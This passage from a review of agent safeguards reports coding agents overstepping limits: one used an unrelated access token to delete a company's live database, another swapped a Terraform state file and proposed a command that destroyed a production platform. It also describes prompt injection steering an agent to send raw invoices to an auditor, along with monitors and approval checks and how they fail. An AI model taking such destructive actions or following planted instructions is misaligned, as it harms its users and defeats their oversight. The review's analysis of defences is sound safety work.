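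Mellafe Zuvic builds this requirement into the program that blocked a change to a merchant's payout account in the LangChain demonstration. No entry on the program's list of verified accounts may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the planner could add an account to the list and then direct money to it. By default, the three toolkits in the audit have no such list. They check that the requested tool exists and, in most cases, that the values have the right form, so the model's request in effect also serves as permission.

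The number of bad requests that reach a check depends on the planner. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. The checking program blocked all 29 unauthorized requests from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again, but with so few attempts, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 9.8%. An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. That value never counts as greater than a spending limit, so a rule against amounts over the limit didn't stop the payment.

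Even a perfect check can't correct what a planner leaves out. If the planner wrongly rejects a customer's claim, it proposes no payment, and the check has nothing to examine. To catch such mistakes, the shop would have to review some of the complaints for which the planner proposed no payment.

### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated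 file and sent a single deletion request. The volume held the live data, and within nine seconds the database and the backups stored with it were gone.

Railway's software worked as documented. Another customer had lost a volume less than two weeks before the PocketOS case, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a deletion request sent through the programming interface takes effect immediately and permanently. In Railway's account of the PocketOS case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab likewise says that the interface treated the agent's request like any other request with a valid token.

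The case lacked both a permission limit and a recovery step. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete databases. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface did not. Railway later recovered the data and added the same undo period to the programming interface.

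Afterward, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The missing safeguards are better established, because Railway has acknowledged them and changed its product.

Two months before, a person was watching when a similar deletion took place. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how he used Claude Code to set up a new website alongside an existing platform for online courses. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of it in a "state file". Events unfolded in this order:

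1. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to build a second one.
2. He saw a long list of new resources, knew that they should already exist, and stopped the agent. He then told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. While it was doing this, he copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent put that file in place of the current one, and Grigorev didn't notice.
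4. The agent proposed a command that removes everything in the state file. It argued that Terraform had created the duplicates, so Terraform should remove them.
5. Grigorev thought that this "looked logical" and let the command run. The state file now described the live platform, so Terraform deleted the live platform.

The deletion erased two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, although several safeguards could have stopped it. Terraform normally lists what it will remove and waits for confirmation, but this command ran with automatic approval. Grigorev also hadn't turned on deletion protection and had no backups outside Terraform's control.

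Limiting the agent to advice might not have saved the platform, because Grigorev found the command reasonable and could well have typed it himself. He now reviews every plan and runs all destructive commands by hand, which will help if the plan lists the resources a command would remove.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the reports that made clear whether the owner could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored. More recently, an agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are folders that point to other folders (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows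 junctions*).

### Correct steps, wrong result

Every step of a task can pass a check even when the steps don't fit together. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes separate checks for individual steps, for how the steps combine, and for the final answer. Its pilot study included checks on individual steps and the final answer, but not on how the steps combine.

One question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, on England's behalf, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent divided the question into four parts:

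1. It looked for Esparza's birthplace and correctly found Guadalajara, Mexico.
2. It looked for the navigator father of a person associated with that region, and wrongly found Giovanni Battista Caviglia.
3. It looked for the explorer of the east coast of "the region" from step 2, and found James Cook. But step 2 had produced a man, who has no east coast.
4. It looked for the navigator named in step 3 and kept searching until it ran out of steps.

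The first three answers passed every check because each was of the expected type and appeared in a text the agent had retrieved. A check on how the steps combine could have caught the mistake at step 3, which needed a region but was given a person as input.

The agent never gave a final answer, so nobody could have acted on a wrong one. With only 47 runs on five questions using one small language model, the study shows that this kind of failure happens but can't establish how often. Planning itself seems to have been the problem in these runs. The agent answered correctly in eight of ten runs with checks and no planner, but adding a planner and checks on its plans reduced that to one in ten.

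Steps that are harmless on their own can do damage in combination when the last step sends something. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw invoices, which the user ruled out.

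Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, close to the 90% in the payment example. When the monitor could block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor works because it keeps its own record instead of relying on the agent's description of what it has done.

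### People as the check

Many companies use a person as the independent check, but two tendencies can make that person less independent than they appear in the system diagram. *Approval fatigue* means that people who receive too many requests stop reading them, as most of Anthropic's testers apparently did when a dangerous command appeared. *Automation bias* means that people accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Grigorev let the deletion go ahead because the agent's explanation was plausible and he didn't look further, even though he hadn't been overloaded with requests.

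Fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may do little for automation bias. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Nearly everyone approved one unnecessary action, a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without it, the share blocked rises to about 68%.

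Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow each kind, forbid it or have the agent ask, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. People in this group received an average of 10.9 requests each, instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead under the rules, people had personally approved 133. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, it is evidence that people don't automatically answer more carefully when they receive fewer requests.

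Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. How closely they examined an agent's work depended partly on how much time they had and how much they trusted the agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat a series of approvals as a lasting preference. Software that offers to stop asking after ten approvals could give the planner permanent authority based on approvals a user gave while tired.

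Many approval requests also contain too little information for anyone to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

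Better information makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
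| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about four more. Reviewers with either of the last two prompts approved seven of 30 harmful requests when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. The study's statements of the combined effect were correct, but in practice they would depend on a monitor that misses some violations.

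Applying the best of these rates to the 1,000 payments gives only a rough idea of what a reviewer would add, because judging payments is a different task and one payment in 50 is wrong, not one in two. Without an automated check, a reviewer would need over nine hours to review all 1,000 payments, and would let through about five wrong ones and block about 139 correct ones.

If the reviewer saw only the 67 payments that the automated check had held back, the review would take about 37 minutes. The reviewer would release 42 of the 49 correct payments but also about four of the 18 wrong ones. Six wrong payments would then go out, instead of the two that got past the automated check. Letting a person overrule a check can therefore release many correct payments, but it also weakens the protection. The shop could avoid the additional wrong payments by letting the reviewer release a payment only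 after confirming it with another source, such as the courier.

Human review adds independent judgment when the person knows something the planner doesn't and can see how it conflicts with the proposal. Grigorev stopped the agent's first mistake that evening because Terraform listed resources that he knew already existed. He didn't catch the second, an hour or so later, because he saw a command and a reason for it but no sign that the agent had swapped the state file.

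### Checking, delay and reversal

Defenders of advisory planners can accept all of the payment arithmetic. They reply that taking away the planner's power to execute creates a step between the proposal and its effect, where another component can check the proposal, delay it or keep a way to undo it. If the planner moves the money itself, the shop has no such step unless the payment system provides one.

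Delay is useful partly because nobody has to judge the request correctly when it arrives. If Railway's 48-hour rule had applied to every deletion, its software would still have accepted the agent's request, but Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and could have undone it. The agent's error rate would have been the same, but Crane's company would have lost a few minutes' work instead of spending a day reconstructing bookings from payment records.

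A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected in which the user's awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, and the rest noticed later or not at all. Those who never noticed had typically had passwords or keys stolen, and a delay doesn't help once an attacker has read those.

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Its purpose is similar to that of the copies Parallax saves before changing a file. After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back and try something else. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the harmful changes appeared to fit the task, so the agents kept them, but the user could still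 reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less often with it.

This success weakens the reply in one respect, because YoloFS lets the agent run commands freely and asks the user to review the results afterward. Operators can therefore delay and reverse the effects of commands without making the planner ask permission for each step. The case for an advisory planner is strongest when an action can't wait or can't be undone, such as paying a stranger who can withdraw the money at once.

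The planner must also have no way around that check. When the PocketOS agent ran, Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours. But the agent found a token on the machine and sent its deletion request through the API, which had no delay. Calling the agent an adviser would have made no difference as long as it had access to a token that could delete the database.

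## How reliable are the checks themselves?

Even a check that a planner can't get around may be wrong. Some checks come with a mathematical proof that no harmful action can pass. But every such proof depends on assumptions about the check's inputs, and those inputs increasingly come from AI models that make mistakes.

### A proof about two ellipsoids

Robots that run on vision-language-action models often knock things over while doing what they were told. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, a filter that developers can add to such a model without retraining it. Suppose a robot has to pick up a bowl and a milk carton is in the way:

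1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, here "red milk carton".
2. A second model finds the carton in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Depth cameras turn the contents of the box into a cloud of points in space. To remove stray readings, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the center and keeps only the largest remaining cluster.
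4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses these points. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
5. As the robot moves, a safety filter based on a control barrier function changes each command just enough to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if their ellipsoids start apart, because the filter keeps the ellipsoids apart and objects inside separate ellipsoids can't touch. The proof applies only if the first model named the right object, the cameras located it correctly, and each ellipsoid encloses its whole object. The third step can break the last assumption by itself, because the discarded points may include the carton's real corners.

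The team tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects near the target or in the robot's path. The robot's model, π0.5, avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. AEGIS also raised the share of tasks it completed from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked objects in front of the ones it needed.

Despite the proof, the robot hit something in 31.1% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to the earlier steps, which sometimes named the wrong obstacle, got its location wrong or underestimated its size. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, which sometimes hit things too.

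### Which assumptions failed?

Tests in a simulator can separate bad perception from other causes of failure, because the exact position of every object is available. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) built a filter similar to AEGIS and tested it both with camera estimates and with the hazard's exact shape and position. The table shows the share of episodes in which a stationary hazard shifted by more than a millimeter, which was 83.4% without a filter.

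| Parts of the robot guarded | Camera estimate | Exact shape and position |
|---|---|---|
| Hand only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Hand, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Perfect perception removed less than a third of the collisions that remained with a hand-only filter, so Hu and colleagues may have blamed perception for too many of them. Perfect perception and guarding more of the arm together removed just over half. Some of the rest may be light disturbances in which the robot never touched the hazard, since the measure counts those too. But the filter also left the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and it only approximated how each part of the arm would move. If no command satisfied all the filter's conditions, the software executed the unverified model's original command.

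AEGIS also assumes that the hazard stays still, since it locates the hazard only once, before the robot starts. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, a filter with an outdated estimate kept 82% of its benefit after the hazard had moved 25 mm, but only 28% after 50 mm. Their own filter tracks the hazard from one camera image to the next. Over six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the collision rate averaged 65.6% without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. In physical tests, a robot arm touched the hazard in three of 16 episodes with the new filter and 11 of 16 without it. Agarwal and Raghunathan present these reductions as experimental results and claim no guarantee for moving hazards.

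*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that updates the obstacles at every step by reading attention inside the robot's own model. A network like π0.5 contains many *attention heads*, components that determine how much weight each part of the input gets. The paper identifies one head that usually concentrates on the object the robot is about to reach for. KNOWS treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most attention, it treats the whole scene as obstacles. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds.

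Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. These are averages over their four groups of tasks:

| Episodes with a collision | Stationary obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 76% |
| Exact starting position, never updated | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% |

The exact position was the better input while it was accurate, but it was nearly useless once the obstacle moved. KNOWS has no proof of safety. Park and colleagues simplified the mathematical condition for keeping two ellipsoids apart and describe the result as a practical safety margin.

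### Safety rules in ordinary language

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained filters to follow written rules that can apply to only some objects, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network receives the rule and the camera images and estimates whether a proposed movement would lead to a violation. If it predicts a violation, the filter looks for a similar movement that the network rates as safe.

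In a block-moving task, the filter reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76% of episodes to 46%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, which may be chance, since each figure comes from 50 scenes. A version that received exact object positions instead of images had collision rates of 46% in the block task and 48% in the wiping task. Better perception might therefore help with wiping, but it did not lower the collision rate in the block task.

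The filter did distinguish forbidden objects from others. When the controller steered the robot straight at an object in the block task, the robot touched it 74% of the time if the rule didn't mention the object and 26% if the rule forbade it. The rate for forbidden objects rose to 52% when the filter hadn't encountered them in training.

Training such a filter requires examples of violations, which the simulator labeled in these experiments. Outside a simulator, some other system would have to recognize them. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could do so, using 250 scenes that violated a rule and 250 that did not. Four of the results show the range:

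| Model | Violations detected | Harmless scenes recognized | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Five of the eleven models missed more than 90% of the violations. The best model overall missed 44%, and the one that found the most violations also flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless scenes.

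Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide in practice, where violations are rarer. If 2% of scenes contained a violation, an operator choosing a check by its accuracy would pick Qwen3-VL-8B, which would be right 98% of the time without detecting any violations, over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which would be right 94% of the time.

Newer models would probably do better. The test was also hard, because any disturbance of a forbidden object counted as a violation, and it isn't always possible to tell from a single moment that an object has moved. But developers use models of this kind to tell a filter what to guard. In six of Agarwal and Raghunathan's 624 episodes with one pattern of movement, such a model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded something else. The overall collision rate was 22.4%, the same as with correct names, so an operator who looked only at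 that rate would not have noticed the problem.

### Permissions compiled from a request

Software policies can also start from a wrong description of what to protect. AGENTCAP's remaining failures came partly from values and data fields that the people writing its policies had overlooked. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) instead has a language model write a new policy for each task.

This model is isolated from emails, web pages and other material that an attacker could alter. It receives only the user's request and a trusted description of the tools, and turns the request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, where its sensitive values must come from and how often the agent may use it. For example, a request to pay BillPay $100 becomes permission for one payment of $100 to BillPay. A conventional program then compares every call with the list, much as AGENTCAP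 compares calls with its policy, and refuses a payment to anyone else.

Isolation keeps attackers away from the model, but it doesn't stop the model from misreading the request. Suppose the owner of the refund shop writes, "Refund order 4417 unless the courier shows it as delivered," and the model leaves out the condition. The list now permits a $60 refund, so the program will approve it even if the parcel arrived, although it has compared the call with the list correctly. To judge how reliable the check is, the shop needs to know how often the model misreads requests as well as how often the program makes a wrong comparison.

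ToolFence limits some of the damage. For example, the program takes each tool's type of effect from the trusted description, so the model can't relabel a payment as a harmless lookup. But the system has to trust the user's request. In one test, the checks stopped 280 of 285 unauthorized calls. The five that passed all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". Li and colleagues consider this an inherent limit of checking where a value came from.

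If a policy omits a necessary step, the program blocks that step, and ToolFence asks another isolated model, the reviewer, whether to add the missing permission. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B under attack, removing the reviewer reduced the share of tasks completed from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% the agent completed with no protection. Attack success hardly changed, at 4.8% without the reviewer and 5.1% with it. Leaving out a restriction was much more dangerous. When the team removed the checks on sensitive values, 24.0% of attacks succeeded.

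The reviewer is also a model, so attackers can mislead it. They can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary step, and the reviewer may grant too broad a permission. On a benchmark of such gradual attacks, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence with the model Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% against an unprotected agent. None of the simpler attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against ToolFence.

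### Adding up several layers

AEGIS and ToolFence depend on a chain of steps, each of which needs the previous one to be right. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating this dependence in *contracts*. Each layer's contract specifies what the layer assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, and the probability that the guarantee holds. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

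Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents and bring water if they need it:

- The user layer compares the plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules before the robot looks at its surroundings.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot may work in the conditions it finds. If a clinical procedure is under way in one room, it removes that visit from the plan.
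- The functional layer monitors the robot's movements and stops it if a resident steps into its path.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least these three layers because the necessary information becomes available at different times. For example, nobody can check a movement before it begins. The argument fits robots better than a refund agent, which has no movements to monitor.

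The probability that all three guarantees hold follows from the chain rule:

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

Suppose the plan is acceptable in 99% of jobs. Among those jobs, the operational layer is right in 98%, and among the jobs that pass both layers correctly, the movements are safe in 99%. Then

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.960

so about 96% of jobs are safe. Out of 10,000 jobs, 100 fail at the first layer, 198 at the second and 97 at the third. No layer fails more than 2% of the time, but together they fail in nearly 4% of jobs. Improving the other layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer were right in only 80% of the jobs that reach it correctly, the total could never exceed 80%.

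Multiplying the layers' success rates gives the exact overall rate only if the second and third rates come from jobs in which the earlier layers succeeded. Engineers usually test each layer separately, and multiplying those rates assumes that the layers fail independently. Bensalem and colleagues give illustrative separate rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, whose product is 78.7%. The true overall rate could be as low as 77%, if no two layers ever fail on the same job, or as high as 90%, if the other layers fail only on jobs that the weakest layer also gets wrong.

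Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate the conditional rates of language model agents, whose steps depend on one another. The rates also need new estimates whenever the model changes. The researchers therefore offer the formula as a target for certification and say it can't yet certify a real system.

### When the planner and the check fail together

When a job needs every layer to succeed, overlapping failures ruin fewer jobs than separate ones, because a job on which all the layers fail is still one failed job. Overlap has the opposite effect on a planner and its check. A wrong action goes ahead only when both are wrong about it, so more overlap between their errors lets more wrong actions through.

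Suppose the shop's planner is wrong on 2% of 10,000 proposals and its check misjudges 1% of them. Multiplying the two rates suggests that two wrong refunds will go out, but 100 will go out if the check's 100 misjudgments all fall among the planner's 200 mistakes. In that case the check misses half of the planner's mistakes, even though it is right about 99% of all proposals. Both cases have the same separately measured error rates, so the shop can tell them apart only by measuring how often the check misses this planner's mistakes.

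A planner and a check are especially likely to share mistakes if the same language model runs both. Bensalem and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar input or an attacker's prompt could then defeat several layers at once. Using different models helps only partly, because the leading models learned from much of the same data and would still be examining the same plan. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even programs written by different people failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a physical model of the robot that shares nothing with the language model.

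KNOWS, by contrast, takes its most important input from the model it restrains. If π0.5 mistakes a wine bottle for the object it should pick up, its attention will probably focus on the bottle, and KNOWS will then remove the bottle from the list of obstacles.

Park and colleagues did not test this case, but one of their experiments suggests the danger is real. They recorded the attention head in 80 episodes without using it to control the robot, and the robot failed in 36. In 89% of the possible pairs of one successful and one failed episode, the head concentrated more on the correct object early in the successful episode. The information KNOWS relies on therefore tends to be worse when the robot goes on to fail.

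### What a check needs to overrule a planner

A check can be worth installing without being reliable enough to justify giving the planner more freedom. AEGIS prevents most collisions, so a robot is better off with it, but nobody should let the robot work among wine glasses on the strength of the proof. To deserve more authority than the planner it restrains, a check should meet four conditions:

- **A low miss rate on this planner's mistakes.** Operators should measure it from the raw input to the final effect. For AEGIS, the relevant figure is the 31.1% of episodes with a collision. After 1,600 episodes, that rate is fairly well known for the simulator, and it is too high for most uses.
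- **Information that the planner can't distort.** The courier's records meet this condition. The planner's summary of those records does not, and neither does a second model that reads only the summary.
- **Control over every route to the harm.** A filter for the hand doesn't restrain the forearm, just as Railway's delay on its website didn't stop a deletion through its programming interface.
- **A safe response when it can't decide.** KNOWS stops the robot if it finds no safe command, whereas Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter lets the original command through.

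The evidence needed to trust a check also depends on what the check is allowed to do. If it can only refuse, its false alarms waste time and leave work unfinished, which is usually tolerable where stopping is safe. AEGIS also changes commands, which can cause new mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that after steering around an obstacle, the arm sometimes ended up higher than in almost any of π0.5's training examples, and at that height the model could behave erratically and fail to finish the task. Similarly, if the shop's check may change the amount or recipient of a refund, it is proposing payments itself, and the shop should require the same evidence for it as for the planner.

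## What the restrictions cost in performance

Restrictions on an agent have four main drawbacks: the agent leaves some tasks unfinished, as when a check wrongly refuses an action and leaves a customer waiting; people have to spend time answering its requests for approval; the checks take time and computing power; and somebody has to write the policies. Designers can often reduce one of these drawbacks by making another worse, so a figure for only one of them can be misleading.

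### Completion with a limited number of approvals

In Costa and colleagues' tests with o1, FIDES finished 61% of tasks, while the basic planner finished 84% without policy checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a February 2026 Microsoft study with several of the same authors, calls such comparisons unfair. FIDES had to finish every task without human approval, while the basic planner acted as if a person had approved its every action.

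The study therefore measures the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

completion at k = tasks completed with k approvals or fewer ÷ all tasks

Suppose the shop's agent completes eight of ten tasks, and those eight need 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5 approvals. Its completion rate is 30% with no approvals, 50% with at most one per task, 70% with at most two and 80% with no limit. The *approval load* is the total number of approvals on completed tasks, here 11.

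The approval load leaves out failed tasks because agents often tried the same forbidden action repeatedly, and a person would soon have stopped them. This can make an agent that fails at the hard tasks look better than it is. With GPT-4o, FIDES had an approval load of 7.8, compared with 59.4 for the basic agent, but it completed only 56% of the tasks, compared with 72%. In these tests, the team counted the actions that needed approval and assumed that a person would have agreed, rather than having anyone approve them.

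One study compared four agents on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, running each experiment five times. The first, a basic agent, needs approval for every consequential action. The second labels the data and needs approval only when an action breaks the policy. The third, FIDES, also hides untrusted data from the planner. The fourth, PRUDENTIA, was developed for the study and takes the policy into account when planning.

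| Agent | o3-mini: completed without approvals | o3-mini: approval load | o4-mini: completed without approvals | o4-mini: approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 | 32.8% | 48.6 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 | 42.5% | 34.6 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 | 53.2% | 36.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 16.4 | 59.4% | 19.2 |

With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, FIDES completed 50.1% of the tasks, 25.8 percentage points more than the basic agent. When both agents could ask for approval as often as they liked, FIDES completed 64.3% and the basic agent 62.5%. FIDES falls behind, by 12.4 points, only if its result without approvals is compared with the basic agent's result with unlimited approvals.

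The fairer comparison assumes that the operator would otherwise make the basic agent ask before every consequential action, but many Claude Code users don't require this. An operator who would have let the agent act without asking gives up 12.4 points with FIDES, or 3.4 with PRUDENTIA, in return for protection against prompt injection.

### Planning around the policy

FIDES doesn't show its planner the rules that the policy engine enforces, so the planner may choose a forbidden step when a permitted one would have worked. PRUDENTIA shows its planner the policy for each tool and the label on the planner's conversation. Before opening a variable that holds untrusted data, the planner must state why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it plans to make afterward. PRUDENTIA enforces the rules in the same way as FIDES.

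PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to *endorse* a piece of data, that is, to vouch for it as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require a consequential action. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and a person has to approve all ten actions. If the person endorses the email first, the planner can carry out all ten after a single request.

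Counting an endorsement as one request understates the work, because the person has to read the whole email. Endorsing the email may also be riskier than approving each action separately. If an attacker has added an item to the list, a person endorsing the email has to spot it in the text, whereas a separate request would show it as a concrete action.

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of the tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals. The gap in completion is about two tasks and could easily be due to chance, since PRUDENTIA's rate varied by about five points between runs.

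If the difference is real, whether it is worth accepting depends on how much each approval and each complaint left for the staff costs. Suppose the refund shop gave 10,000 complaints a month to agents with these rates. At 33 seconds per approval, the median time for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, PRUDENTIA would save about 17 hours of approvals. It would also leave the staff 250 more complaints, or about 21 hours of work at five minutes each.

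Both models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones. PRUDENTIA's advantage is much larger with GPT-5, which was released that summer and is covered in the study's appendix. PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of the tasks without approvals, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. The basic agent completed about as many, 72.3%, but only with unlimited approvals. The approval load was 7.3 for PRUDENTIA and 41.3 for FIDES. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained for long reasoning, did worse with PRUDENTIA than with FIDES when it couldn't ask for approval. It seems that a model must already be able to plan around a policy.

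### Paying in time and computation

PRUDENTIA's additional planning makes tasks more expensive. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents with labels only, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with PRUDENTIA. Travel tasks, the most expensive group, averaged 6.3 cents with PRUDENTIA. The percentage increases are large, but these amounts are small compared with the 25 cents that half a minute of a person's time costs at $30 an hour. The team had not tried to reduce the cost.

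The added delay may matter more than the added expense. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA averaged 7.9 turns on a banking task, compared with 2.6 for labels only, and a user has to wait for each turn.

Much of the delay in other designs also comes from calls to language models. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that monitors the requests a coding agent's programs make to the operating system and has a model judge the critical ones. On ordinary software tasks, the model made 7.8 judgments per task. The average time rose from 60 to 108 seconds, and the cost rose by 38%, or about a third of a cent. AgentSentinel, a similar system that made 63.7 model calls per task, added 356% to the time and 364% to the cost. AgentSpec, which relies on written rules, added almost nothing to either.

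Rules take little computation to run because people have done the work beforehand. *AgentBouncer* suggests reducing its overhead by listing more resources in advance as allowed or forbidden, which would replace some computation with policy writing.

How a system refuses an action also affects how much performance it loses. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which usually stops only the offending process or network connection and leaves the agent running. The agent detects the failure and tries another way. Across four models, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. A design that ended the session after each refusal would lose every task in which it raised a false alarm.

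Training the model to resist attacks, instead of restricting what it can do, also reduces performance. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models trained this way rejected more than 90% of attacks in single exchanges and raised few false alarms. But as agents, they sometimes failed at the first step, before they had read any outside data, and then kept retrying. They ran out of time on two to three times as many tasks as models without the training.

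### Newer models and a more permissive check

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a design from October 2026 on three newer models: gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. PACE makes two checks before each tool call. The first is whether untrusted or secret data could influence a risky action, and the second is whether the user's request authorizes what the call would do. In the version they tested, the second check can overrule the first, so a payment the user requested can go ahead even if untrusted data influenced the call.

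PACE reduced useful work by at most 2.92 points on the full benchmarks. The table shows the results on AgentDyn, whose tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life. CaMeL is an earlier design in which the plan can't depend on data the agent reads along the way. Progent restricts an agent's tool calls with written policies.

| Tasks completed on AgentDyn | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
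|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63.4% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| PACE | 60.5% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Progent | 27.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |

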